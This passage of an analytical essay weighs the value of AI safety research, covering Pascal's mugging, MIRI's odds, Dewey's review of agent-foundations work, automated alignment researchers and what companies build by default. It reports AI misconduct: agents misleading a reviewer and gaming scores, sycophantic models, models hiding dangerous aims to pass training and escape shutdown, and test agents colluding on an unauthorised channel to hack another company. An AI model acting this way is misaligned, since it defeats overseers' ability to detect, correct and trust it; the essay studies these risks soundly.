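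*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base decisions on such figures. If that is right, it weakens the case for working on AI more than it affects the choice between research and lobbying, because the overall level of risk and the number of lives at stake cancel out of that comparison. Without the first row, the gap between the two cases shrinks from a factor of 17,500 to about 270. The size of the field accounts for a factor of 10 of that, replaceability for 8, and the effect of a doubling for only about 3. The two cases could easily differ more on the effect of a doubling, since nobody has measured it for either kind of work.

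Very high estimates also need a correction for their own unreliability, as Karnofsky argued at GiveWell in 2011. If most charities are far from exceptional and a rough calculation rates one as exceptional, an error in the calculation is a likely explanation. Suppose charities typically differ from a good benchmark by about a factor of ten either way, and a calculation rates one option at 1,000 times the benchmark. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the benchmark is 0, the spread between charities is 1, and the estimate is 3. If the calculation's typical error is also a factor of ten, the best central estimate is 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, or about 30 times the benchmark. If its typical error is a factor of 100, the best central estimate falls to 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, or about four times the benchmark.

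The same correction applies to trajectory work, and it reduces the less reliable estimate more. Someone with an unreliable estimate that research is ten times better than lobbying should therefore act on a ratio much closer to one.

### MIRI's "medium probability"

In 2013, people disputed both how large MIRI's chances of success were and whether they needed to be large. Yudkowsky did not want support for the institute to rest on a tiny chance of success multiplied by an enormous benefit. He had claimed a medium probability, which in these discussions meant something like 1 or 10 percent rather than the odds of a lottery ticket. A reader asked for the basis of this claim in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*

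Yudkowsky answered that hardly anyone else was doing the work. One more person adds little to a rope that many are already pulling, he wrote, but this was "not a well-tugged rope". He also thought people underestimated the odds because they expected important things to be difficult. If friendly AI were an ordinary mathematical problem, they would expect paid researchers to make progress on it.

His critic replied that he expected progress but doubted MIRI would succeed, because it was racing against people working on an easier problem, and getting 80 percent of the way would not help if everyone died first. The rope argument gives good reason to think that one more researcher adds more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. But it does not show that the total chance of success is anywhere near 10 percent, because a neglected problem may also be impossible to solve.

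The critic still thought that if humanity did reach a good future, MIRI had a 10 to 50 percent chance of having been of value along the way. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought this was far too high for the chance that the institute would make the decisive difference, because others could do the work later. If a few dozen people could solve the problem within 50 years, he argued, a large part of the AI community could solve it much faster once the danger was visible. So could a few hundred AI systems that were not much cleverer than people but ran 1,200 times as fast. Another participant doubted that such systems would help in time. He expected them to be better at technical problems than at the philosophical ones he thought friendliness required, and so to speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI.

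Shulman nevertheless wanted people to fund MIRI, because he thought the threshold was much lower than 10 percent. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, and most political activists will not swing an election. Astronomers knew before they began tracking asteroids that they would very probably find none heading for Earth. Governments had spent more than $100 million on that work, when the risk of a dinosaur-killing impact was roughly 1 in 100 million per year.

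The asteroid risk over a century is about one in a million. If removing all of it is worth $100 million, removing a 10 percent risk is worth $10 trillion, and an organisation that costs $1 million a year for ten years needs to lower the risk by only one in 10 million to justify its cost. The comparison is based on what governments have been willing to pay, so it doesn't quite show that the money was well spent. It also assumes that MIRI would lower the risk at all. Astronomers could use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody had comparable evidence for MIRI's effect.

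Yudkowsky disliked the whole discussion and had no idea, he said, how to estimate such probabilities. He said that successful plans usually succeed in ways nobody foresaw, which are open only to people who kept working on the hardest part of the problem. Shulman replied that MIRI was asking people for money and time they could use elsewhere. He asked whether it would have been better to have ten smart people working on friendly AI from 1960 to 1980, or a billion dollars, a large supporting movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. His view has some merit as advice to someone already doing the research, because constant doubt about the odds can stop people from finishing hard projects. But a donor with several options needs some idea of the odds, even if only relative ones.

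### Pascal's mugging

If the chance that one person makes the difference is 1 in 70,000, or 1 in 600 million, spending a career on AI safety research may seem foolish. Philosophers discuss this worry as Pascal's mugging, after a puzzle by Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. You hardly believe him, but he can keep raising the promise until the benefit multiplied by its probability is worth more than the wallet. Almost everyone thinks handing it over would be a mistake, but it is hard to explain why.

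One answer to *Pascal's mugging*, given in the Effective Altruism Forum's guide to the problem, is to assume that great influence is rare in proportion to its size. If the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, the mugger gains nothing by raising n. The rule gives a typical person about a 1 in 10 billion chance of deciding the fate of 10 billion people, which is the even share that the Global Priorities Project used as its standard. A safety researcher who claims a 1 in 70,000 chance is claiming more than 100,000 times that share. That is a bold claim, but not an absurd one for someone who has joined a field of about a thousand people. The same rule makes estimates that also count trillions of future people much less plausible.

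The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the objection to a wider audience in 2015, after people at a conference told him that AI risk mattered however small the chance of reducing it. He asked how anyone could tell a success probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that MIRI had disowned this kind of argument years earlier, and that being unsure of a probability is no reason to think it tiny. The post quoted Rob Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, on political campaigning. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and said he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering because of such odds.

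A commenter defended Matthews by arguing that nobody had evidence for any particular figure, so 10⁻¹⁵ was as reasonable a guess as a larger number. This objection is stronger than the one that the odds are small, because Wiblin could work from vote totals and the number of campaigners, and AI safety has no such records. But 10⁻¹⁵ needs support too. Even with the low case's values for everything else, the logarithmic formula gives a figure that small only if doubling the field removes about two millionths of one percent of the risk.

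Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, uses ordinary safety work to show that a small probability alone doesn't make something a Pascal's mugging. Engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skips some of the required training will probably never need it, yet people admire pilots who prepare anyway. AI safety does lack one advantage of aviation, which has millions of flights a year in which to check that its precautions help.

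Whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that the work makes the difference, not on how likely doom is. Many people miss this when they answer the objection by saying that the risk of doom is high. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), gives an example in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Hell has a probability of 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will probably go badly still has to argue that their own work could prevent it.

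Thornley believes one more person could change the odds, because the situation is unsettled and most of his readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. This shows that the chance of making a difference is above one in a "bajillion", the figure in his story, but a short chain of acquaintances is weak evidence of influence, since everyone else has one too. His argument is also about persuading powerful people, so it supports work on the default course of corporate AI development more directly than it supports research.

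A commenter on Thornley's post said that the reply he criticised usually belongs to a different debate, about what society or the US government should do. A government can change the overall risk by a large amount, so citing a high risk is a good answer in that debate. It fails only as an answer to an individual deciding whether to change careers. Another commenter argued that the two questions are connected. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and if they all follow a rule of not bothering, they all end up worse off. This seems right for a community, but a single recruit should still use the marginal figure.

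All of these arguments assume that the work can only help or do nothing. In the 2013 thread, a participant objected that multiplying a small chance of success by a vast benefit would not justify MIRI's research if the research might also bring dangerous AI sooner. Readers of Thornley's argument raised the same problem about the field as a whole. If a researcher has 14 chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe and 10 in a million of causing one, the net benefit is 4 in a million, less than a third of the original estimate. If the second figure is 15, the work does more harm than good in expectation.

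## Whether foundational research reaches the systems companies build

The estimates of one researcher's effect treated all safety research alike, but foundational research, such as a theorem about ideal reasoning, can make AI systems safer only once engineers can apply it. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his estimate of how likely that was. The foundation had given MIRI a grant the year before, despite stating strong reservations about its research.

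Dewey assessed the part of that research known as highly reliable agent design, which aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He gave four examples of the problems it covered. The first was how an AI should learn about a world that contains the AI itself, and perhaps other agents that are simulating it. The second was how it should make decisions when copies of it face the same choice or other agents can predict what it will do, without becoming an easy target for threats. The third, which MIRI studied, was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what an AI already knows but take too long to work out. For example, a chess player who knows the rules perfectly can still be unsure who wins from a given position. The fourth was how an AI can trust a successor much cleverer than itself when it can't run through the successor's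 thoughts in advance.

Ideally, theorists would combine the answers into a full description of an AI pursuing a goal, however much computing power that AI would need. The closest they had was AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations and would need unlimited computing power.

### Why understanding might have to come first

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this work. Their detailed versions neither persuaded them nor seemed to match what MIRI believed, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

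1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people will be unable to correct many such systems once they are capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make an advanced system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Developers therefore need that understanding before they build the system.

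Supporters of foundational research want basic science because it might protect against problems nobody has thought of, so their argument doesn't depend on any particular failure. They can cite Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, whose attempts to resolve basic confusions mattered in ways nobody could have predicted.

Dewey agreed that people would be unable to intervene in some advanced systems, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying. He also agreed that everyone should be very worried if nobody could give a convincing account of why a particular advanced AI was safe. But that account could come from the way engineers trained the system, or from experiments on it, rather than from a complete theory of rational agents.

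Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought the summary was decent but rewrote the third premise. He said that many mistakes that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

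Soares thought a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work, and that the next most likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. He therefore did not expect most serious flaws to kill everyone. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would probably be because it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or because it could see that its AI was misaligned but couldn't fix it in any reasonable time. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it needs only the claim that late repairs are hard. Such developers would badly want a workable method if one existed. Foundational research could help them mainly by raising s, the chance of having such a method in time, while a careless company would also need to be persuaded to use it.

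### Dewey's odds

Dewey gave the theory about a 25 percent chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case of engineers using a complete set of axioms to design an AI system or to predict, explain or fix its faults. AIXI had inspired a couple of accomplished researchers, a much weaker kind of usefulness. Few people saw promise in describing modern machine learning this way, and previous attempts had mostly taught researchers little about the systems they were building. Even a correct theory might need so much computation that any practical approximation would lose the properties that made it attractive.

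He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. Their responses suggested that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other technical work, although the foundation called this conclusion particularly tentative. Poor communication didn't seem to explain their assessment, since the reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and in several cases some thought the work novel and impressive.

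Dewey knew that experts can overlook good work. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory that few professional philosophers had taken up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously told him they thought well of it, and he had no comparable support from AI researchers for the rest of MIRI's programme.

Taking both concerns together, he put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent, if relatively little other alignment research took place. When he considered that other research, he was about 75 percent confident that a different approach looked more promising, training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If people endorsed every step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision could come only from a series of steps that all looked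 acceptable. Paul Christiano, who had done most to develop the idea, argued that the system would not need a perfect picture of human values, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed, and a system can learn the rest by asking before it acts.

Dewey's estimate therefore fell to about 10 percent, meaning he expected other work to make theory unnecessary in roughly half the cases where it would have helped. He called this lower figure the one relevant to decisions. The 20 percent figure assumes that other people mostly aren't working in the field, but funders are adding to a field where others already are. If a grant raises the chance of a mature theory by one percentage point, it adds 0.2 points to the chance that theory significantly helps developers under the 20 percent estimate, but only 0.1 points under the 10 percent estimate.

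Even 0.1 points would overstate the gain in p, the overall chance that AI turns out friendly, because the theory could help significantly without being enough for success. Dewey also estimated only whether developers could benefit from the theory, and they might not pay to use it.

Dewey's advice on funding was more favorable than the 10 percent might suggest. Few others would fund or do this work, so money for it would make a large counterfactual difference if the theory turned out to matter. MIRI could expand with money alone, whereas most other safety projects also needed a lot of attention from Open Philanthropy's staff. But most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants came from attracting skilled people to the field, and highly reliable agent design attracted few. Dewey was excited to support some of this work, enough to keep gathering evidence and to give other researchers a chance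 to become advocates. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

He also credited MIRI's staff with being among the first to explain the alignment problem clearly. Because thoughtful people with that record disagreed with him, he thought it would be wrong to give them only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth.

### How MIRI and others replied

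Soares thought AIXI was a poor test case because it mostly combined insights that AI researchers already used separately. He preferred to cite Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose basic theories help engineers choose the right tools and tell whether they are making progress. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any realistic AI must reason about facts it has no time to deduce, and people who understand how it does this can better check what it is trying to achieve.

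Another commenter drew a comparison with concurrent software, in which several processes share the same data. Programmers can easily let two processes change a record at the same moment, or leave each waiting forever for the other to finish. Computer scientists developed temporal logics to state requirements exactly, such as "every process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". These logics don't cover a program's speed or appearance, but they help engineers design and check one difficult part of it. A theory of agents might be useful in this limited way without describing a whole AI system. Dewey's standard of a complete description may therefore have been too strict, although he was reporting what MIRI's own work aimed at.

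Dewey suggested testing the theory of logical uncertainty on a program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player. AlphaGo chooses moves by estimating the results of calculations too long to carry out, which is a form of reasoning under logical uncertainty. If the theory could explain how such a program might fail, that would be good evidence that it applies to real systems.

One commenter suspected that Christiano's rival proposal looked promising mainly because people had discussed it at most a tenth as much as MIRI's and so had found fewer of its faults. Christiano answered that his proposal was more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that MIRI's would run into many of the same difficulties later. The commenter also pointed out that all four technical advisers in the MIRI grant investigation had a background in machine learning or favoured methods based on it. Christiano was one of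 the four. This doesn't show that they were wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety since the field's early years, worried that an AI limited to reasoning its human overseers approve of could lose to one whose owner allows anything that works. MIRI's defenders hoped that a deep theory would yield designs both safer and more capable, so companies wouldn't have to choose between safety and capability. Another commenter thought that safe AI would very likely remain at a large disadvantage, and that MIRI's approach faced the same problem.

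The value of theory also depends on how suddenly advanced AI arrives. If its abilities jump unexpectedly, developers get one attempt and need to have the fundamentals right beforehand. If progress is gradual, they can test each system and learn from its failures. One reader of the exchange objected that an AI with the wrong goals might cooperate as long as it needed people, so even years of gradual progress would give no warning.

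### What became of the programme

MIRI no longer relies mainly on foundational research. In 2025 an employee, giving a personal opinion and not MIRI's official position, told a sceptical donor that donations had once paid mostly for alignment research papers. More recently, the employee said, they had paid for a technical governance team and for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares for general readers, and its promotional campaign.

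The employee judged the foundational programme "a slam dunk at the time", saying that it produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. In MIRI's second big effort, in 2020 and 2021, many of its staff worked on one ambitious and speculative idea. This produced essentially nothing, though the employee still thought it had been absolutely the right bet. For years MIRI had also kept research private by default, because it feared bringing superintelligence closer, and this made the results harder for outsiders to judge.

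The donor wanted to know which projects had succeeded, how anyone could tell, and what they had cost. The employee could offer only general lessons, such as that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often. The bad result of 2021 doesn't prove the decision to try was wrong, since a reasonable gamble can fail. But the donor's complaint is fair, because it's hard to tell a reasonable gamble from a mistake without a record of what people expected beforehand. Influence on how researchers talk about agency is also a much lower standard than Dewey's, which was significant help in building an aligned system.

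The case that foundational research will apply to the systems companies build has weakened since 2017. A large part of Dewey's 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of the time. The leading companies still build neural networks and train them on data, so his reasoning now implies an estimate below 25 percent. The finished theory might still help people understand any advanced system to some degree, as one reader had expected, much as the mathematics of cause and effect helps a little in understanding neural networks.

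Critics have asked why the rise of neural networks changed so little in MIRI's argument. The employee replied that Yudkowsky had never based the argument on one kind of AI, and that neural networks made matters worse because engineers grow them instead of designing them part by part. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but not of the research programme, because a theory meant for systems that people design part by part is less useful if nobody builds them that way. Growing systems instead of designing them also strengthens Dewey's second premise, that developers don't understand what they are making.

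*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's summary, reports that MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom near 99 percent and now want to stop the development of advanced AI altogether. They expect to fail but consider every other strategy worse. The outsider found this hard to reconcile with the much lower odds of disaster given by Christiano and other experienced researchers, and suggested that people both work hard on alignment and slow AI development to allow more time for it.

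A commenter on the summary attributed MIRI's confidence to its beliefs about how any powerful mind must work. One is that a superintelligence will care about future states of the world in a way that makes it resist shutdown or changes to its goals. If the commenter is right, MIRI's theory has affected the default course of AI development by leading its own researchers to campaign for a halt.

### Work that AI systems could do instead

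Foundational research loses value if AI systems will do the same work before companies need it. Carl Shulman argued in 2013, in the comments on *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, that a few hundred fast AI systems could finish in under a month what a few dozen people could do in 50 years. At 1,200 times human speed, 50 years of work takes about 15 days, even if having more workers adds nothing. This assumes that the work is mostly thinking, because faster AI systems would not shorten a week-long experiment.

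Wei Dai doubted that such systems would help in time. He found it easy to imagine an AI that was a powerful planner but useless on philosophical questions about consciousness, the foundations of mathematics or how to make decisions. Shulman answered that such an AI could predict what human philosophers would conclude, and that this was close enough. Dai replied that any system able to do that from general intelligence alone would already be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and therefore dangerous.

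Shulman then proposed giving weaker AIs small tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer can check, or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. People could chain these tasks together, have the AIs check one another and inspect a random sample. Dai pointed out that doing 50 years of work in a month means doing about 20 months of work every day, so human checking would have to be minimal. Dai also expected such AIs to speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI, so he thought they would help only if people could agree to hold back the most powerful systems in the meantime. Shulman accepted that this was the biggest challenge. He hoped that the leading project would be more than a month ahead of its rivals, or that the leaders would cooperate.

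According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and the company wants to know whether they can also speed up alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

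Anthropic followed this in August 2026 with a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covered ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and shared what they learned.

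Three to five public tests measured each fault. The score for a test was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of its gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any one test does not improve. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

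Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people needs more care. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven faults. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20 percent. But the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one, which must have closed roughly 70 percent of the gap if that 20 percent is relative. The researchers also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents had about 150 attempts, and the best of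 150 noisy scores will overstate how well the method works.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a full run with five agents cost at most $960, excluding the computing for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs with a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one.

Human work still mattered, though less visibly. People had chosen the faults and built the tests, and on sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they ran each condition only once.

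In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The trial measured only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

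A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but in eight they misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed the title to a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

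The experiment answers part of Dai's doubt by showing that AI systems can already replace a good deal of human labour on faults that people have defined and can measure. Foundational research mostly deals with problems that nobody has managed to define, and the experiment did not test AI systems on those.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why the difference may persist. Some research questions have no clear test, and human judgement about them is reliably poor. If developers train agents to win human approval on such questions, the agents will make errors that people don't notice, even if the agents are good at philosophy and don't sabotage the research. They may also make mistakes no person would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

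Combining evidence is especially difficult. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous goal. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the risk is at least 5,000 times higher. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions. Physicists once believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, but experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous AI before anyone corrects the mistake.

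### Whether AI mathematics makes theory more valuable

In May 2026 Kumar, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that progress in AI strengthens the case for theory. Kumar expected AI systems to be near-superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027, well before they could automate AI research as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had given median dates of June 2028 for an automated programmer and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If both predictions are right, there will be about 15 to 21 months in which proofs are easy to produce and AI research still depends heavily on people. Researchers could use that time to prove things about AI systems that previously took too much work. The guarantees these proofs provide would matter most if alignment is hard.

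Kumar thought almost nobody was preparing for this. An AI model estimated total investment in the relevant organisations at $105–145 million, of which $79 million belonged to one British government programme. Kumar knew of essentially no one building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. On this view, the field needs better tools for specifying exactly what a proof about an AI system should establish, and for getting useful proofs out of AI models. It also needs organisations that can use large sums well, and Kumar thought such organisations and talented people were scarcer than money.

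One commenter asked why theory should help safety more than it helps companies build stronger AI. They said theory had barely affected the progress of neural networks in 20 years, and that a better understanding of how networks learn might mainly produce faster training methods. Someone replied that companies can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method may have to work the first time. This is a good reason to think that safety needs theory more, but companies can still use the theory too.

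Another commenter thought that solving almost any well-defined mathematical problem would not help much with advanced AI, because most of the work is in turning a philosophical worry into mathematics. Kumar agreed that this kind of insight was essential but expected it to come faster once proofs were easy to produce. A theorist who proposes a definition could learn within hours whether it has absurd consequences, and discard it if so. That seems plausible for subjects already close to mathematics, such as decision theory. Kumar conceded that other questions are still too far from a formal statement for this to help much.

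Shulman's argument and Kumar's can both be right. If AI tools make a theorist m times as productive, but there is a probability r that AI systems would produce the same results in time anyway, the tools raise the theorist's marginal value only when:

m·(1 − r) > 1

With r at 0.6, the tools have to make the theorist more than 2.5 times as productive. For someone who proves theorems others already stated, r may soon be close to 1, and no likely gain in speed would make up for that. For someone who works out which theorems would matter, r is probably much lower, but m may also be small if most of that work happens before there is anything to prove.

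## What companies build if nobody intervenes

Better theory can help only in futures where ordinary commercial development would have failed, which have a combined probability of 1 − d. Companies train their systems to please customers, which connects the systems' behaviour to somebody's preferences. This makes it unlikely that companies will build systems whose goals are literally unconnected to human preferences, as people who put d near zero often say they will. But the connection may be too weak to keep a very capable system friendly, and it could fail in three ways. The feedback that a company trains on may differ from what its users want. A system may learn to pursue something other than good feedback. Or every system may obey its owner while competition between the owners moves the whole economy away from human interests.

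### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, then adjusting the model to give more answers like those rated highly. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity* (2022), Holden Karnofsky compares two rules a model could learn this way: answer honestly and helpfully, or give whatever answer the rater will think is correct. If the rater is wrong about 2 questions in 100, a model following the first rule gets approval on 98 and a model following the second gets it on all 100, so training favours the second rule.

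Karnofsky considers having a panel check every hundredth answer. This would catch mistakes peculiar to one judge, but it would also reward any answer that misled the panel. He cites an early example in which researchers used human feedback to train a robot to pick up objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The same thing happened to a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard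 tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The quick withdrawal is good evidence that companies correct faults that embarrass them. But the ratings that made the model worse came from customers, and customers in the trial preferred the resulting model, so milder flattery might have stayed in the product for years.

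Batu El and James Zou, of Stanford University, studied this kind of pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). (Bloggers use "Moloch" as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model simulated the customers, voters and readers, who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on these choices and measured how much harmful content the models produced. The table gives the results they emphasised.

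| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harm increased even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. These are relative changes, so if 5 posts in 100 contained disinformation before training, about 14 would contain it afterwards. The experiment shows which way commercial training pushes a model, but it is weaker evidence of how far companies would let it go. Real customers can demand a refund, warn other buyers or sue, which the simulated customers couldn't do, though voters and social media users have fewer ways to punish someone who misleads them.

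In both cases the models still did something their audience wanted at the time, which is far from having goals unconnected to human preferences. The damage from today's systems is mostly limited, but a much more capable system could mislead its judges about more important matters, and they would be less likely to find out.

### Goals that nobody chose

Karnofsky's default scenario assumes that AI able to automate most scientific work arrives in a world much like today's. It also assumes that companies build this AI by trial and error without understanding how it works inside, keep pushing it to be more independent and ambitious, and take no specific measures against the dangers he describes. Even a system trained on good feedback could still learn to pursue something other than what the feedback was meant to teach.

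An AI has an "aim", in his sense, if it makes choices and plans to reach a particular state of the world. The chess program Deep Blue aimed for checkmate, though it didn't want anything the way a person does. An AI shopping assistant could similarly aim to find a great television at a great price, and lying to a seller might help it do that.

Training may not give an AI the aim its company intended. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but it produced people who want status and pleasure, and who invented birth control. An AI rewarded for producing useful technology might likewise come to seek power, or the digital record of human approval that accompanied each success in training. An AI with almost any ambitious aim would behave well during training if it understood its situation, because misbehaving would lead its developers to change it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues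 warned of this in 2010. Such an AI would also have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain control of resources, since both help with most aims.

In Karnofsky's scenario, companies see warning signs, such as AI systems embezzling money, and retrain those systems or shut them down. This stops only misbehaviour careless enough to get caught. Suppose 100 of a company's AI agents have dangerous aims, and 60 act on them at once while 40 wait until they can avoid getting caught. If the company catches all 60 and corrects them properly, incidents fall to zero but 40 dangerous agents remain in use. If retraining instead teaches 30 of the 60 to avoid getting caught, 70 dangerous agents remain and the company's safety record looks just as good.

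The scenario describes a harsher default than d does. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to stop their products from stealing, and many already employ safety researchers, so the default includes some countermeasures. Karnofsky adopted the assumption to make the problem clear and planned to relax it in later essays. He was less convinced by the claim that unintended aims would be ambitious enough to threaten humanity than by the other steps. He also noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

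In the most relevant incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

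The agents did something nobody at OpenAI wanted, but their apparent motive was a recognizable one. They were interested in how OpenAI would score them, which is close to the record of approval in Karnofsky's list. If that reading is right, the incident counts against the claim that trained systems pick up goals at random. It is hardly reassuring, though, because the agents attacked another company in pursuit of something as minor as a scoring method.

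It is also only one incident, in a test that asked for hacking, and investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did. The incident doesn't show that the agents would have pursued the same goal elsewhere. Their cooperation is also worrying, because some people hope that many AI systems with different goals would keep one another in check. Karnofsky thought this possible but would not rely on it, because systems trained in similar ways might share aims, and systems with different aims might still make a deal. OpenAI was also slow to recognise what had happened. The attack ended on 13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

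### Why customers might get what they ask for

Jacob Steinhardt predicted that customers would push developers to get an AI's goals right, and much of the AI industry since 2013 fits that prediction. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, and companies spend heavily on making their models follow them. By default, companies may therefore build models that do the tasks customers set, even if nobody cares about the long-term future.

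Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argues that this is likely to continue as AI becomes more capable, because checking behaviour is easier than producing it. Someone who can't write software can still see that a program crashes, and a patient can tell whether a treatment worked without knowing how to invent it. Companies could then reject bad behaviour by systems cleverer than their staff and use those rejections in training.

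This works best when results are quick and visible. It works much less well for a 20-year investment plan, or for the hard-to-judge research questions that worried Bowkis and colleagues. It also assumes that the system doesn't choose its mistakes to get past the checker. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of accidental errors may catch none of the errors a system chooses because reviewers tend to miss them. Barnett's argument gives a good reason to expect commercial AI to be useful and well behaved in most of its work, but only a moderate reason to trust it in the rare cases Karnofsky worries about.

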